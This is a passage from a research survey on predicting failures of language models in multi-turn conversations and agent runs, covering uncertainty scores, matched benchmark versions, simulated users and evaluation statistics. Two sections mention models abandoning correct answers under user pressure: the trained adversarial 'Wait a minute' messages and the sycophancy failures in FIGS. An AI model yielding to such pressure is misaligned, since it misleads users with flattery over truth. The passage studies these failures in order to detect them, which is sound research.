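Some methods try to model how doubt at one step affects the rest of the run. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give each step's uncertainty Uᵢ a weight Wᵢ and combine the N steps with a root mean square:

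U(run) = √((1/N) × Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²)

Squaring makes a very uncertain step count for more. With equal weights, and uncertainty taken as one minus confidence, the two runs in the first table score 0.31 and 0.25. The run with the single weak turn now ranks as riskier, as it did under the minimum.

The weights are supposed to be larger when a run has gone off course. A language model measures how far the run has moved from the original question and how poorly each tool result fits the action that produced it. A statistical model uses these distances to estimate whether the run is on track, moderately off or far off. People have to label the steps of example runs to train this statistical model.

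SAUP worked well on some question-answering tasks in which the model could search for information and no user was present to change the request. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that need several facts, SAUP's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.599 for semantic entropy. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, another set of multi-step questions, its AUROC was 0.778, slightly below the 0.781 of a plain average over steps.

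Bouchard and Chauhan tested five adaptations of the idea on their own runs, and all did badly, averaging between 0.426 and 0.434 on τ²-bench, compared with 0.53 for the best fixed token-probability score. The version with equal weights scored 0.426, so the weights were not the main problem. The token probabilities were already related to failure in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers acknowledge that this was not a full test of SAUP, because their records had no separate reasoning text or labelled steps.

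Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision yₜ into two parts:

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The first part is the uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that comes from those decisions. Suppose a model searches in the north in half of its runs and in the centre in the other half, and always books where it searched. Given the search, the booking is certain, so the first part is zero. The second part is log 2, or about 0.69, because the booking could easily have gone the other way. As with semantic entropy, this method can't detect an error that the model makes in every run.

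Calculating the second part exactly would require exploring every possible path. UProp instead samples ten runs by default. At each step it samples ten possible decisions, follows one, and uses the spread among the ten to estimate how much uncertainty carries over to the next step.

UProp had an average AUROC over five models of 0.771 on tasks that involve operating a Linux computer and 0.628 on StrategyQA. Ordinary entropy, averaged over the steps of the same sampled runs, reached 0.748 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its average on the Linux tasks to 0.718, but this drop exaggerates the value of the inherited part, since ordinary entropy does better than the reduced version. UProp's gain over ordinary entropy is about two to four points, which is modest for so much sampling.

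### Do other studies agree?

Other work on tool-using models also finds that confidence measures designed for single answers transfer poorly to whole runs. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on the airline and retail tasks and found neither sequence probability nor stated confidence adequate for predicting failed runs. The riskiest steps were repetitive and made little progress. *TRACER* (2026) scores each step by the largest of four warning signs: improbable wording, repetition, a mismatch between an action and its result, and a gap between what the user and the model are doing. It then focuses on the worst steps of the run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) computes 48 features of the whole run, including how confidence changes between steps. A model stuck in a loop can be confident at every step, so these signs could catch failures that token probabilities miss,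 but they should also have to predict failure better than the number of turns does.

Lin and colleagues propose an evaluation protocol that includes a comparison of this kind. At every step, the model states the probability that the whole task will succeed. Their main measure, TC-ECE, is the expected calibration error of these forecasts against the final outcome, with all steps pooled. Because pooling can hide poor calibration at particular steps, they also report the gap at each one:

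gap(t) = average forecast at step t − success rate of the runs that reach step t

They compare each predictor with a baseline that uses only the step number. The baseline can't use the final length of the run, because that isn't available while a live system is running. To estimate margins of error, they resample whole runs or whole tasks, since the steps of one run share an outcome.

| Model and task | AUROC of stated forecast | AUROC of step number | Early gap | Late gap |
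|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.562 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.755 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.768 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The difference in the first row could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts predicted outcomes clearly better than the step number did on HotpotQA, where most runs took about three steps, but they were overconfident throughout. All four models were overconfident late in their runs. In ALFWorld, this is partly because successful runs finish early, so most of the remaining runs fail, and the models didn't lower their forecasts to match.

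The comparison supports Bouchard and Chauhan's finding that no score is reliable everywhere, but it doesn't show that stated forecasts are useless in long runs. The AUROCs pool all steps, and failing runs contribute more of the late ones. Llama's average forecast rose from about 0.6 early in the run to more than 0.8 late, which could push its pooled AUROC below 0.5 even if the forecasts ranked the runs correctly at each step. Pooling helps the step number, because it separates early steps from late ones. But like any turn counter, the step number is the same for every run at a given step, so a monitor can't use it to choose which of those runs to stop.

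## Building conversations that can test a predictor

Conversations don't always produce state errors. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of safety awareness in everyday conversations with images, tests 16 models on full conversations and on single prompts that contain the same messages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.6 points higher on the single prompts, but GPT-6 Sol scored 2.7 points lower and Claude Opus 5.5 scored about the same. Many of GPT-6 Sol's failures in the full conversations would probably have happened in a single prompt too, so a predictor could catch all of them without showing much ability to predict state errors. To test that ability, a researcher has to build conversations that cause state errors and versions of the same tasks that don't.

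### Matched versions of each task

A builder needs at least four versions of each task, all with the same information.

| Version | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Complete prompt | The original task in one message |
| Consolidated prompt | Everything the user says in the conversation, in one message |
| Sharded conversation | The same pieces over several turns, with the model's replies in between |
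| Conversation without replies | The same user messages, with a placeholder instead of each reply |

A model that fails the complete prompt lacks some knowledge or ability. If it passes the complete prompt but fails the consolidated one, the new wording is the likely cause. The smaller models that Laban and Hayashi tested kept only 86% to 92% of their score when the task was reworded as a list of pieces, so comparing their scores in conversation with their scores on the complete prompts would exaggerate the effect of conversation.

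Comparing the consolidated prompt with the conversation then isolates state errors. If an error disappears when a placeholder replaces the model's replies, the content of those replies probably caused it. But the placeholder also shortens the history, so a careful builder adds a version that replaces the replies with unrelated text of the same length.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* reports a test of this kind. A language model flagged 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 responses for carrying over something wrong from earlier replies, such as a bug or an invented fact. The researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier replies with passages from Wikipedia or random code. None of the new responses were flagged. They conclude that the content of the replies causes these errors, not their length. But this result was almost guaranteed, because a judge that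 looks for material from earlier replies will find none when those replies have been swapped for unrelated text. Checking the new responses against a known correct answer would be a fairer test.

Laban and Hayashi also tried a version in which the user repeats everything said so far in every message. GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.1% to 65.3%, compared with 93.0% on the complete prompts. Repetition brings the pieces together, so the small gain suggests that the distance between them is not the main problem.

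When a task has the user change a value, the consolidated prompt can keep the old value and the correction, in the order the user gave them, while the complete prompt states only the final requirements. A model that passes with the complete prompt but fails with the consolidated one may have trouble with the correction itself, even without a conversation.

### Several runs of each version

Suppose a model solves a task 80% of the time in every version. If we run each version once, the model will pass the consolidated prompt and fail the conversation 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2) by chance, and this will look like a state error.

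Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rerunning only cases in which a model had consistently failed or consistently passed. With five runs of each version, the model above would pass every consolidated prompt and fail every conversation only about once in 10,000 tries. But this strict rule excludes tasks that a model solves some of the time, which are common in sharded conversations. A test for predictors should keep these tasks and record a success rate for each version. Laban and Hayashi used ten runs per version, which is a reasonable number.

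Even then, the comparison can't classify every failure. If a model solves a task in 90% of runs with the consolidated prompt and 60% of runs in conversation, about 10 of the 40 failures in 100 conversations would probably have happened anyway, but the success rates don't show which 10.

### A benchmark with matched versions

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TurnWiseEval, a benchmark that makes this kind of comparison. It puts each request from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary chat prompts, at the end of a conversation with up to eight user messages. The earlier messages are on related topics but contain nothing the model needs to answer the request, and GPT-4 wrote the replies to them. The tested model answers each request with and without the conversation, and GPT-4.1 picks the better answer. A win rate of 50% for the answers given in conversation would mean the conversation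 made no difference.

GPT-5.2 reached 47.6%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and Olmo 3.1 32B 34.0%. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%. So conversation history can affect a model's answers even when none of it is relevant.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. GPT-5 Nano beats GPT-4's single-prompt answers 68.2% of the time when it answers in conversation and 68.0% of the time when it answers a single prompt, which suggests no loss. Yet its answers in conversation beat its own single-prompt answers only 41.1% of the time. Only the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers, so a model that writes more briefly in conversation could score below 50% against its own single-prompt answers even if it has not become worse.

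A training experiment raises a similar doubt. Training on 10,000 synthetic conversations raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 against itself from 30.1% to 41.9%. When Graf and colleagues cut each conversation down to a single exchange, the win rate still rose to 40.2%. The win rate evidently depends on more than skill at conversation.

TurnWiseEval's pairing suits tests of failure predictors, but its tasks don't, because an answer can lose a comparison without being wrong, and a request that doesn't depend on the history can't show whether the model has dropped a constraint or used an outdated value.

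### Labels at every turn

A predictor that runs before each reply needs a label for each turn-state. Kamiński and colleagues assign these labels with a fixed rule. For every conversation, they list the pieces of information the task requires, called the sufficiency set. The label switches from "underspecified" to "answerable" once the user has revealed them all.

In one task, the user bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each, which raises $108. In one run, the user didn't mention the donation until turn 4, so the first three turn-states were underspecified. At turn 3, Qwen3.5-9B answered $144. Its multiplication was correct for what the user had said so far, but it had answered too early. A test of failure predictors needs a label for the reply as well as for the turn-state, because a model can also reply well to an underspecified turn-state by asking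 a question.

If the last message always completed the task, a predictor could succeed just by recognising the end of a conversation. To prevent this, 21% of the conversations contain enough information before the last message. That was too few, since a turn's relative position was still a strong clue to its label. Spreading the message that completes the task evenly over the turns would be safer.

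The labels also needed correcting. A language model had generated 504 conversations, and eight annotators checked them, each taking 59 alone and 32 in common with the others. They flagged 26.6% of their verdicts on mathematics and 23.0% on programming, but only 0.4% on sentences written from data. Most flags arose because the model had padded the sufficiency sets with details that only confirm what anyone would assume. In the muffin task, such a detail might be that none of the muffins burned. If the set includes it, the label switches to "answerable" too late, and a correct answer counts as premature.

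A second model from a different family then repaired the sets, following prewritten rules that let it remove items but not add any. The researchers dropped 58 mathematics conversations in which the question came last, 19 whose flags the repair did not account for and 4 with conflicting judgements, which left 423. The researchers did the annotation themselves, so the check was not independent, but it did reveal a fault that would have distorted the results.

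Open-ended replies are harder to label by rule. In TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues write down what a good final reply must contain and what it must not. A language model looks for these elements in the reply, and ordinary code decides whether the reply passes. When people audited 100 scenarios, 87 passed all three of their checks, including whether the criteria were valid. The different models used to find the elements agreed with human judgements in 88% to 90% of the cases audited. Some of a predictor's apparent mistakes on such a test will therefore be labelling errors.

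### Controls inside the conversation

The matched versions show where errors come from. The builder also has to vary the turns within a conversation to find out what a predictor responds to.

It is useful to add a turn that contains no information, like the placebo hints in the guessing games. Several irrelevant turns in a row extend the same test. For example, the user might spend five turns on museums before returning to the hotel, with the hotel requirements unchanged. If a predictor's warnings grow stronger over those five turns, they may reflect a real increase in risk, since long histories can cause errors, or only the number of turns. Comparing the model's error rate with and without the extra turns shows whether the risk really increased.

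Changed values work best in pairs like those Dokme and Heck used, in which the user either confirms a change or drops it. In a hotel pair, both conversations would mention both areas and show the user hesitating. A predictor that only detects phrases such as "on second thought" will give them similar scores, even if the model handles one correctly and the other wrongly.

### Recorded and self-produced histories

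A builder can give every model a recorded conversation or let each model write its own replies. A recording is cheaper and gives every model the same input, and people have to check its labels only once. A researcher can also regenerate one reply many times from the same point.

Recorded user replies may no longer fit the conversation when the new model behaves differently from the old one. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded "yes" or "that one" makes no sense if the new model has asked something else.

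Chen and colleagues compared four ways of running the same 200 cases.

| User messages | Earlier replies | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Recorded | 32.5% |
| Recorded | Written by the tested model | 35.0% |
| From a simulated user who reacts to the replies | Written by the tested model | 36.5% |
| From fixed templates | Written by the tested model | 43.5% |

The first three averages are close, but many individual results changed. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, and replayed the first model's user messages to the second. The second model still wrote its own replies, but it now passed 45.8% of these scenarios. Replaying the user messages from the failed runs to the model that had passed turned 54.2% of its passes into failures. Replaying user messages from a model's own earlier run changed only 3.6% of results.

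They conclude that a recording depends on the model that took part in it, which is plausible because a simulated user says different things to different models. But they chose recordings that had ended with the opposite result, and some of those may have been easier or harder for any model. Replaying a second run of the same model that had ended differently would distinguish between these explanations.

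Testing predictors is another reason to prefer conversations in which the model under test wrote its own earlier replies. Scores based on token probabilities or activations depend on the whole text, and another model's replies may be unlike the text that the tested model would produce. Those replies may also lack the early mistakes that the tested model would have made.

However, a model that writes its own replies needs enough tokens to finish them. Kamiński and colleagues capped replies at 384 tokens, which cut off 17% to 63% of them, depending on the model. Between conversations with and without a cut-off reply, AUROC differed by up to 0.10 for probes trained on dialogue and up to 0.15 for probes trained on single prompts. The direction of the difference varied between models.

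A sensible compromise is to save the conversations each model produces, so that every predictor for that model scores the same turn-states. A smaller set of shared recordings can then show whether a difference between two models comes from their predictors or from their conversations.

### The simulated user

When the tested model generates its own replies in the conversation history, something has to play the user, usually a language model. The main risk is that this simulated user, which has access to the whole task, mentions a requirement, such as parking, before the script calls for it. The label for that turn is then wrong.

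Kamiński and colleagues tightly restrict what the simulator can say. When the tested model asks a question, a language model only selects the unrevealed piece that answers it, and the simulated user sends that piece word for word. A vague question gets the next piece in the script, and a question that no piece answers gets a fixed reply that there are no further details. One person checked 60 exchanges, judged 56 correct, and found none in which the simulated user had revealed too much.

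That is a good result, but from a small sample. The true rate of correct exchanges could plausibly be between 84% and 97%. Even at 93%, about one in four conversations with four such exchanges would contain a mistake, if mistakes are independent. Laban and Hayashi, whose simulator also rewords each piece, checked several hundred whole conversations instead. They found errors by the simulator or the automatic marking in fewer than 5%, and errors that hurt the tested model in fewer than 2%.

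The simulator in TurnFlow has more freedom but still follows rules. One language model records what the last reply did, fixed rules decide how the user should respond, and a language model writes the message. Replacing the simulator's underlying model changed each tested model's pass rate by at most 4%.

The builder should compare each transcript with the script to separate the simulator's errors from the model's. If the script included parking but the simulated user never mentioned it, a search without parking is correct for that conversation. The builder should either grade the conversation against what the user said or set it aside. Counting these cases for each model is useful because a model that asks many questions gives the simulator more chances to make errors.

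If a simulated user complains whenever the model ignores a requirement, a predictor can identify the failure from the complaint. That may be useful in a real product, but it doesn't show that the predictor can detect an error before the user does. A classifier given only the user's messages can measure how well those messages alone predict failure.

### How simulated users compare with real ones

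Simulated users are easier for a model to help than real people are. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, and compared them with 31 simulators. The tested model completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. About 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of those from the GPT-4o simulator. Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and other details all at once.

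A user who gives all the information at once turns the conversation into something close to a consolidated prompt. A test with such a user will therefore contain fewer state errors than real use, and probably fewer cases where the model answers before it has enough information.

The same study suggests that outcome labels can be wrong, so a predictor that disagrees with them isn't always mistaken. Of the runs that τ-bench marked as failures, the human customers considered 70.6% successful. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement comes from known faults in the benchmark, and some may come from customers not noticing that the model changed the wrong record.

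Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the user simulator moved GPT-4o's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, and with 39.0% on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with one.

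They take this to mean that simulators underrate the model on hard tasks and overrate it on moderate ones. Part of the pattern arises because they chose the tasks after sorting them by the results of five simulated runs. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 33% chance of failing all five runs. Its success rate would then appear to rise with any new users, human or simulated. New simulated runs would show how much of the gap is real.

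Checks on simulators can miss serious faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) planted ten defects in a simulator, including dropped constraints, a changed goal and a habit of approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks each detected only five or six. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they designed it after seeing what the others had missed, which makes the result less impressive. Their main recommendation, to check individual conversations as well as averages, is still sound for predictor tests, because averages over many conversations can look realistic while one simulated user ignores a constraint.

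### Conversations that search for failures

Fixed tests can stop producing failures as models improve. On one older set of questions, in which the user wrongly disputes a correct answer, three of five newer models never abandoned the correct answer. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, trained a small model to write more effective user messages. The small model reads the conversation so far, writes one or two messages, and gets a reward when the tested model fails.

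After a few thousand queries, the trained messages succeeded in 45% of cases on average, taking the better of two training methods for each model. In one case, Qwen3-8B correctly named Novak Djokovic as the winner of a tennis tournament, defended the answer once, and then apologised and agreed that the winner was Alexander Zverev.

The method isn't always better than a fixed test. In a task about remembering a user's preferences, the trained messages caused failures in 19% of cases on average, while 20 hand-picked examples from an existing benchmark did so in 25%. The trained messages did better only on the two largest models.

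They also lack variety. In the disputes over facts, the small model's messages settled into one pattern: they open with "Wait a minute", repeat what the target model said and declare it wrong. If a test set combined these failures with successes from ordinary conversations, a predictor could score well by recognising the pattern. The set should at least include conversations in which the same kind of message did not change the target model's answer.

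A test also needs ordinary conversations, because hard cases alone can't show how many false alarms the predictor would raise on them. In the conversations studied in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, 36.4% of user messages could stand alone, without anything said earlier, and a system will run its predictor on all of those too. Adaptive search may be most useful when it is rewarded for finding failures that the predictor rated as safe, because these show what the predictor misses.

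### One hotel item in every version

The hotel conversation from earlier can serve as an item if it gets two more turns and the search tool requires an arrival date. The sufficiency set is then the area, the price, the parking requirement and the dates.

| Turn | What the user adds | Requirements after this message | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants a cheap hotel in the north | Cheap, north | Underspecified |
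| 2 | Needs free parking | Cheap, north, parking | Underspecified |
| 3 | Asks whether breakfast is usually included | No change | Underspecified |
| 4 | Prefers the centre after all | Cheap, centre, parking | Underspecified |
| 5 | Arrives on Friday for two nights | Cheap, centre, parking, Friday, two nights | Answerable |
| 6 | Mentions that it is a birthday trip | No change | Answerable |

The task is complete before the last message, and turns 3 and 6 do not change the requirements. The same item appears in six versions.

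| Version | What the model receives | Correct area |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt | "Find a cheap hotel in the centre with free parking, for two nights from Friday." | Centre |
| Consolidated prompt | All six messages as one list, including the north and the later change | Centre |
| Sharded conversation | The six messages one at a time, with the model's own replies | Centre |
| Conversation without replies | The six messages one at a time, each followed by "Acknowledged" | Centre |
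| Withdrawn change | The sharded conversation, but at turn 4 the user considers the centre and stays with the north | North |
| Longer history | The sharded conversation, with five turns about museums between turns 4 and 5 | Centre |

Suppose a model searches correctly in ten out of ten runs with the complete prompt, nine with the consolidated prompt, five in the sharded conversation and eight in the conversation without replies. Ten runs of one item are too few to rely on, but the same pattern over many items would mean most failures are state errors and that the model's own replies contribute to them. A likely cause would be a summary at turn 2 or 3 that repeated "north".

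Each run also gets its own labels. A search in the north after turn 4 uses an outdated value, and a search without parking has lost a constraint. A search at turn 2 is too early, even if the model later corrects it. If the model asks for the arrival date at turn 2, it has replied correctly to an underspecified message, so a predictor that warns of an error there has raised a false alarm.

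## Measuring a predictor across turns

Even on a test with matched versions of each task, a single overall score can hide that a predictor misses state errors, because the score also counts ordinary failures that occur with the consolidated prompt too.

### Scoring state errors separately

Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks, once from a consolidated prompt and once in conversation. It succeeds both times on 100 tasks, fails both times on 40 and fails only in conversation on 60. A predictor has an AUROC of 0.9 when we compare the 40 ordinary failures with the 100 successes, and 0.5 when we compare the 60 state errors with the same successes. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

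overall AUROC = (40 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.66

Validation on the consolidated prompts would give about 0.9. The model solves the 60 tasks in consolidated form, so they count as successes. If the predictor scores them about the same as the other 100 successes, it will still rank most of the 40 failures above them.

An AUROC of 0.66 looks weak, but with 10 state errors instead of 60, the same predictor would score (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5) / 50, or 0.82, while still doing no better than chance on state errors. The overall figure depends on the mix of failures, which varies between models and tests. Reporting separate AUROCs for state errors and other failures, each measured against the same successes, avoids this problem.

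Tasks that a model solves only some of the time are harder to divide. In the earlier example of a task with 40 failures in 100 conversations, about 10 would have happened anyway. A researcher can give each of the 40 failures a weight of 0.75 in the AUROC for state errors and 0.25 in the other AUROC, although this rough method tends to make the two AUROCs more similar.

When a task moves from the consolidated prompt to the conversation, the risk score should also rise more for the 60 state errors than for the 100 tasks that succeed both times. A rise alone means little, because the format can shift a score by a large amount, as it did for P(Sufficient) in the guessing games.

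### What the turn number predicts on its own

Many failures happen late in a conversation. In *FIGS*, only 6% of the sycophancy failures that a judge model cited were in the first reply, and 57% to 63% were in the last two. The judge quotes the clearest failure, so some may have begun earlier. A predictor can therefore appear accurate just because its score grows with the number of turns.

In a hypothetical set of 100 five-turn conversations, the failure rate rises from 10% at turn 1 to 50% at turn 5, and the predictor is just the turn number.

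| Turn | Failures | Successes | Pairs with a success at an earlier turn | Pairs with a success at the same turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 900 |
| 2 | 20 | 80 | 1,800 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 5,100 | 2,100 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | 9,600 | 2,400 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 15,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 150 | 350 | 31,500 | 9,500 |

There are 150 × 350 = 52,500 pairs of a failure and a success. The turn number ranks the failure as riskier in 31,500 of them and ties in 9,500, so

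AUROC = (31,500 + 9,500 / 2) / 52,500 = 0.69

The turn number is useful, since a system could reasonably be more careful at turn 5 than at turn 1. But a predictor that uses only the turn number gives every example within a turn the same score, so its AUROC within that turn is 0.5.

Researchers should calculate the AUROC separately at each turn and report how many failures and successes occurred at that turn. They can then average the AUROCs across turns, weighting each by its number of failure-success pairs.

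Researchers should also score simple baselines on the same turns: the turn number, the length of the history and a classifier that reads only the user's words. In the probe-transfer study, that classifier matched the trained probes. Kamiński and colleagues also tried a logistic model that used the turn number, total number of turns, task type and context length. It beat the probes by 0.07 to 0.10 within turns.

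That baseline partly relies on hindsight, because it includes the total number of turns. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of such hindsight on HotpotQA, where the step number alone had an AUROC of 0.562 and adding the run's final length raised it to 0.645. Final length was strongly related to success, since runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time and those that reached the six-step limit only 13%. The most informative comparison adds the predictor to a baseline without hindsight and measures how much this improves predictions over the baseline alone on new conversations.

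### Splitting the data

Consecutive turns of a conversation share most of their text, and a probe could recognise the shared text. All turns of a conversation should therefore go on the same side of the split, as should all versions of a task. The six versions of the hotel item should count as one unit.

Splitting by conversation isn't enough when several models answer the same questions. In their survival study, Li and colleagues put the same 700 questions to nine models and divided the conversations so as to balance models and subjects. They don't mention keeping all conversations about a question in the same split, so a question could appear in training with one model and in the test set with another, with nearly the same user messages. This overlap probably couldn't help their simpler statistical models much, but a flexible classifier could learn from it which questions are hard.

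Researchers should also choose the layer and the threshold using only training data, because choosing them from test results makes the predictor look better than it is. A threshold can fail on new data even if the predictor's scores still rank the questions well. When Kamiński and colleagues applied a threshold learned on other datasets to two of their models, it flagged 94% to 99% of mathematics questions as unanswerable and none of the questions that came with a passage from one reading-comprehension set. Within each set, the scores still usually ranked the questions better than chance.

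A quick check on the procedure is to shuffle the training labels and refit the probe, which should give an AUROC near 0.5. Kamiński and colleagues got 0.486 to 0.496 this way for their turn-level probes. This check can reveal that a procedure leaks test labels, but not that a probe has learned superficial wording.

Margins of error have to respect the same grouping. If N turns come in conversations of m turns each, and the results of two turns in the same conversation have a correlation of ρ, then for an average such as the failure rate they are worth only about

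N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent turns. With 1,000 turns in conversations of five and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 333. The usual solution is the bootstrap: draw whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculate the result and repeat many times. If the test includes several runs of each task, the researcher should draw whole tasks.

Each repetition of the resampling should refit any part of the predictor that learns from data. Lin and colleagues' recalibrated confidence score had a calibration error of 0.028. The 95% interval for that error was 0.018 to 0.076 when they resampled only the finished predictions, and 0.017 to 0.133 when they also repeated the fitting.

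### Ranking, calibration and accuracy after abstention

Lin and colleagues found an extreme case of good calibration without useful ranking. After recalibration, Llama-3.1-8B's success forecasts in the household tasks had an ECE below 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.498. Recalibration had made the forecasts almost constant at 11%, the average success rate over all steps. Their Brier score of 0.098 matched that of a constant 11% forecast (0.11 × 0.89).

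Recalibration can also leave errors at particular turns. For Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts on HotpotQA, it reduced the pooled ECE from 0.125 to 0.028, but forecasts late in the run remained about as overconfident as they were before recalibration. The gap between forecast and outcome at each turn shows these errors and their direction. The ECE at each turn is less dependable because it tends to be too high in small groups. In a simulation by Lin and colleagues with perfectly calibrated forecasts, the worst step typically had an ECE 2.2 times the pooled ECE.

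Neither ranking nor calibration directly gives the accuracy of the answers that remain after a system withholds the riskiest ones. In the 200-task example, suppose a threshold flags 30 of the 40 ordinary failures and 5% of the other tasks (5 successes and 3 state errors). The system withholds those 38 answers and gives the other 162.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy of the 162 answers given |
|---|---|---|
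| Consolidated prompts | 80% | 94% |
| Conversations | 50% | 59% |

Both rows use the same predictor and threshold. A developer who validated them on single prompts would expect about 6% of the answers to be wrong, but in conversation 41% would be. Reports should always give accuracy after abstention alongside the share of questions answered, since a system can raise its accuracy by refusing to answer almost everything.

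### How early a warning comes

For a predictor that watches a whole conversation, lead time is the number of turns between the first alert and the failure:

lead time = turn of failure − turn of first alert

Whether an alert comes before the failure depends on which event counts as the failure. In the hotel conversation, the model might write at turn 4 that it will keep looking in the north, search there at turn 5 and book a room at turn 6. An alert at turn 5 comes one turn before the booking but one turn after the first mistake. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses the first critical error that the model doesn't later correct as the dividing line. That is a sensible choice, although someone can identify that error only after the run ends.

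The choice can greatly change where the event falls in a run. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed run was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns were rated highly relevant, and the first such turn came on average 59% to 84% of the way through, depending on the dataset. In ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks, it came at 69%. Lin and colleagues used exact checks of progress in the same environment and found the first error a fifth to a third of the way through. The two studies used different runs, but the gap suggests that a mistake can happen long before the coming failure is obvious from the transcript.

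A predictor can catch many failures and still give almost no warning. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared their monitor with older methods on four sets of tasks for tool-using models. On three of the four, two of the older methods caught 81% to 100% of failed runs, averaged over several settings. But the older methods' average lead times were 0.03 to 0.12, apparently as a share of the run, compared with 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard. Huang and colleagues also note that a model trained to predict failure within the next three steps won't necessarily give three steps of warning, since three steps is only the period its predictions cover.

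Average lead times usually leave out the failures that the monitor missed. The monitor built by Li and colleagues warned of 76% of failures, and the median lead time for those was two turns. We can therefore be sure of at least two turns of warning in only about 38% of all failing conversations. Leaving out missed failures also distorts comparisons, because a monitor that catches only the obvious cases may seem faster. It is clearer to report the share of all failures with at least one, two or three turns of warning.

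### How false alarms add up

A false-alarm rate of 5% per turn sounds low. But if the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a ten-turn conversation without any failure is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

If a predictor raises an alarm in 5% of conversations at each turn, and the alarms are independent, 64% of conversations will have at least one alarm within twenty turns. Real alarms are rarely independent, because a conversation that looks risky at turn 4 often looks risky at turn 5. If the same 5% of conversations set off the alarm at every turn, the total stays at 5%. If no conversation sets it off twice, the total reaches 50% over ten turns. Researchers should therefore measure the rate per conversation directly, for conversations of different lengths, because the rate per turn isn't enough to calculate it.

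Evaluators also have to decide how to score a conversation in which a model makes a mistake and corrects it. If the conversation counts as a success, a well-founded alert counts as a false alarm. Research on human conversations has a similar problem. Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, forecast whether online discussions will turn into personal attacks. They found that alerts based only on the current risk ignore the chance of recovery and cause avoidable false alarms. Their method simulates how a tense discussion might continue before deciding whether to alert. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) scores how well a forecaster withdraws its warnings, and separates correct withdrawals from incorrect ones. A test of chat models could similarly report corrected mistakes as a separate group.

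### Conversations that end without a failure

Statisticians call a conversation "censored" if it ends without a failure, because a failure might have come later. The survival models described earlier account for censoring, and ignoring it can distort the estimated failure rate.

Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1. Another 40 end there because the user has finished, and 50 continue to turn 2, where 10 fail. The risk is 10% at the first turn and 10 out of 50, or 20%, at the second. The chance of failing by turn 2 is therefore 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28%. Counting the 40 conversations that the user finished as successes would give 20%, and leaving them out would give 20 out of 60, or 33%.

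The 28% is correct only if the users who left faced the same risk of failure as those who stayed. Users may leave because the answers are getting worse, or because their task was easy. A test with a fixed number of turns avoids this problem up to its last turn.

A different bias arises when researchers stop each conversation at its first failure. Suppose half the tasks have a 40% risk of failure at every turn and the other half have a 5% risk. The average risk at turn 1 is 22.5%. By turn 5, most of the hard conversations have failed, so the average risk among those that remain is 9.8%, even though the risk in each conversation hasn't changed. A predictor's performance may also rise or fall between turns 1 and 5 because the mix of tasks has changed.

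One solution is to continue every conversation to a fixed length and label each reply, including those after the first failure. If that isn't possible, researchers should at least report how many conversations remain at each turn. Lin and colleagues add that researchers should switch off any rule that stops or repairs a conversation when the predictor gives a warning, or else correct for it, because the warnings would otherwise affect which cases are used to test the predictor.

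### Thresholds that limit false alarms

Some recent methods control the false-alarm rate for a whole conversation. In the simplest, the researcher records the highest risk score from each of a set of successful conversations and chooses the threshold from those scores. This works because a conversation sets off an alarm if its highest score passes the threshold. The recorded scores already reflect any correlation between turns.

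Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a version of this called conformal risk control. With n successful conversations and a limit of ε on the false-alarm rate, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

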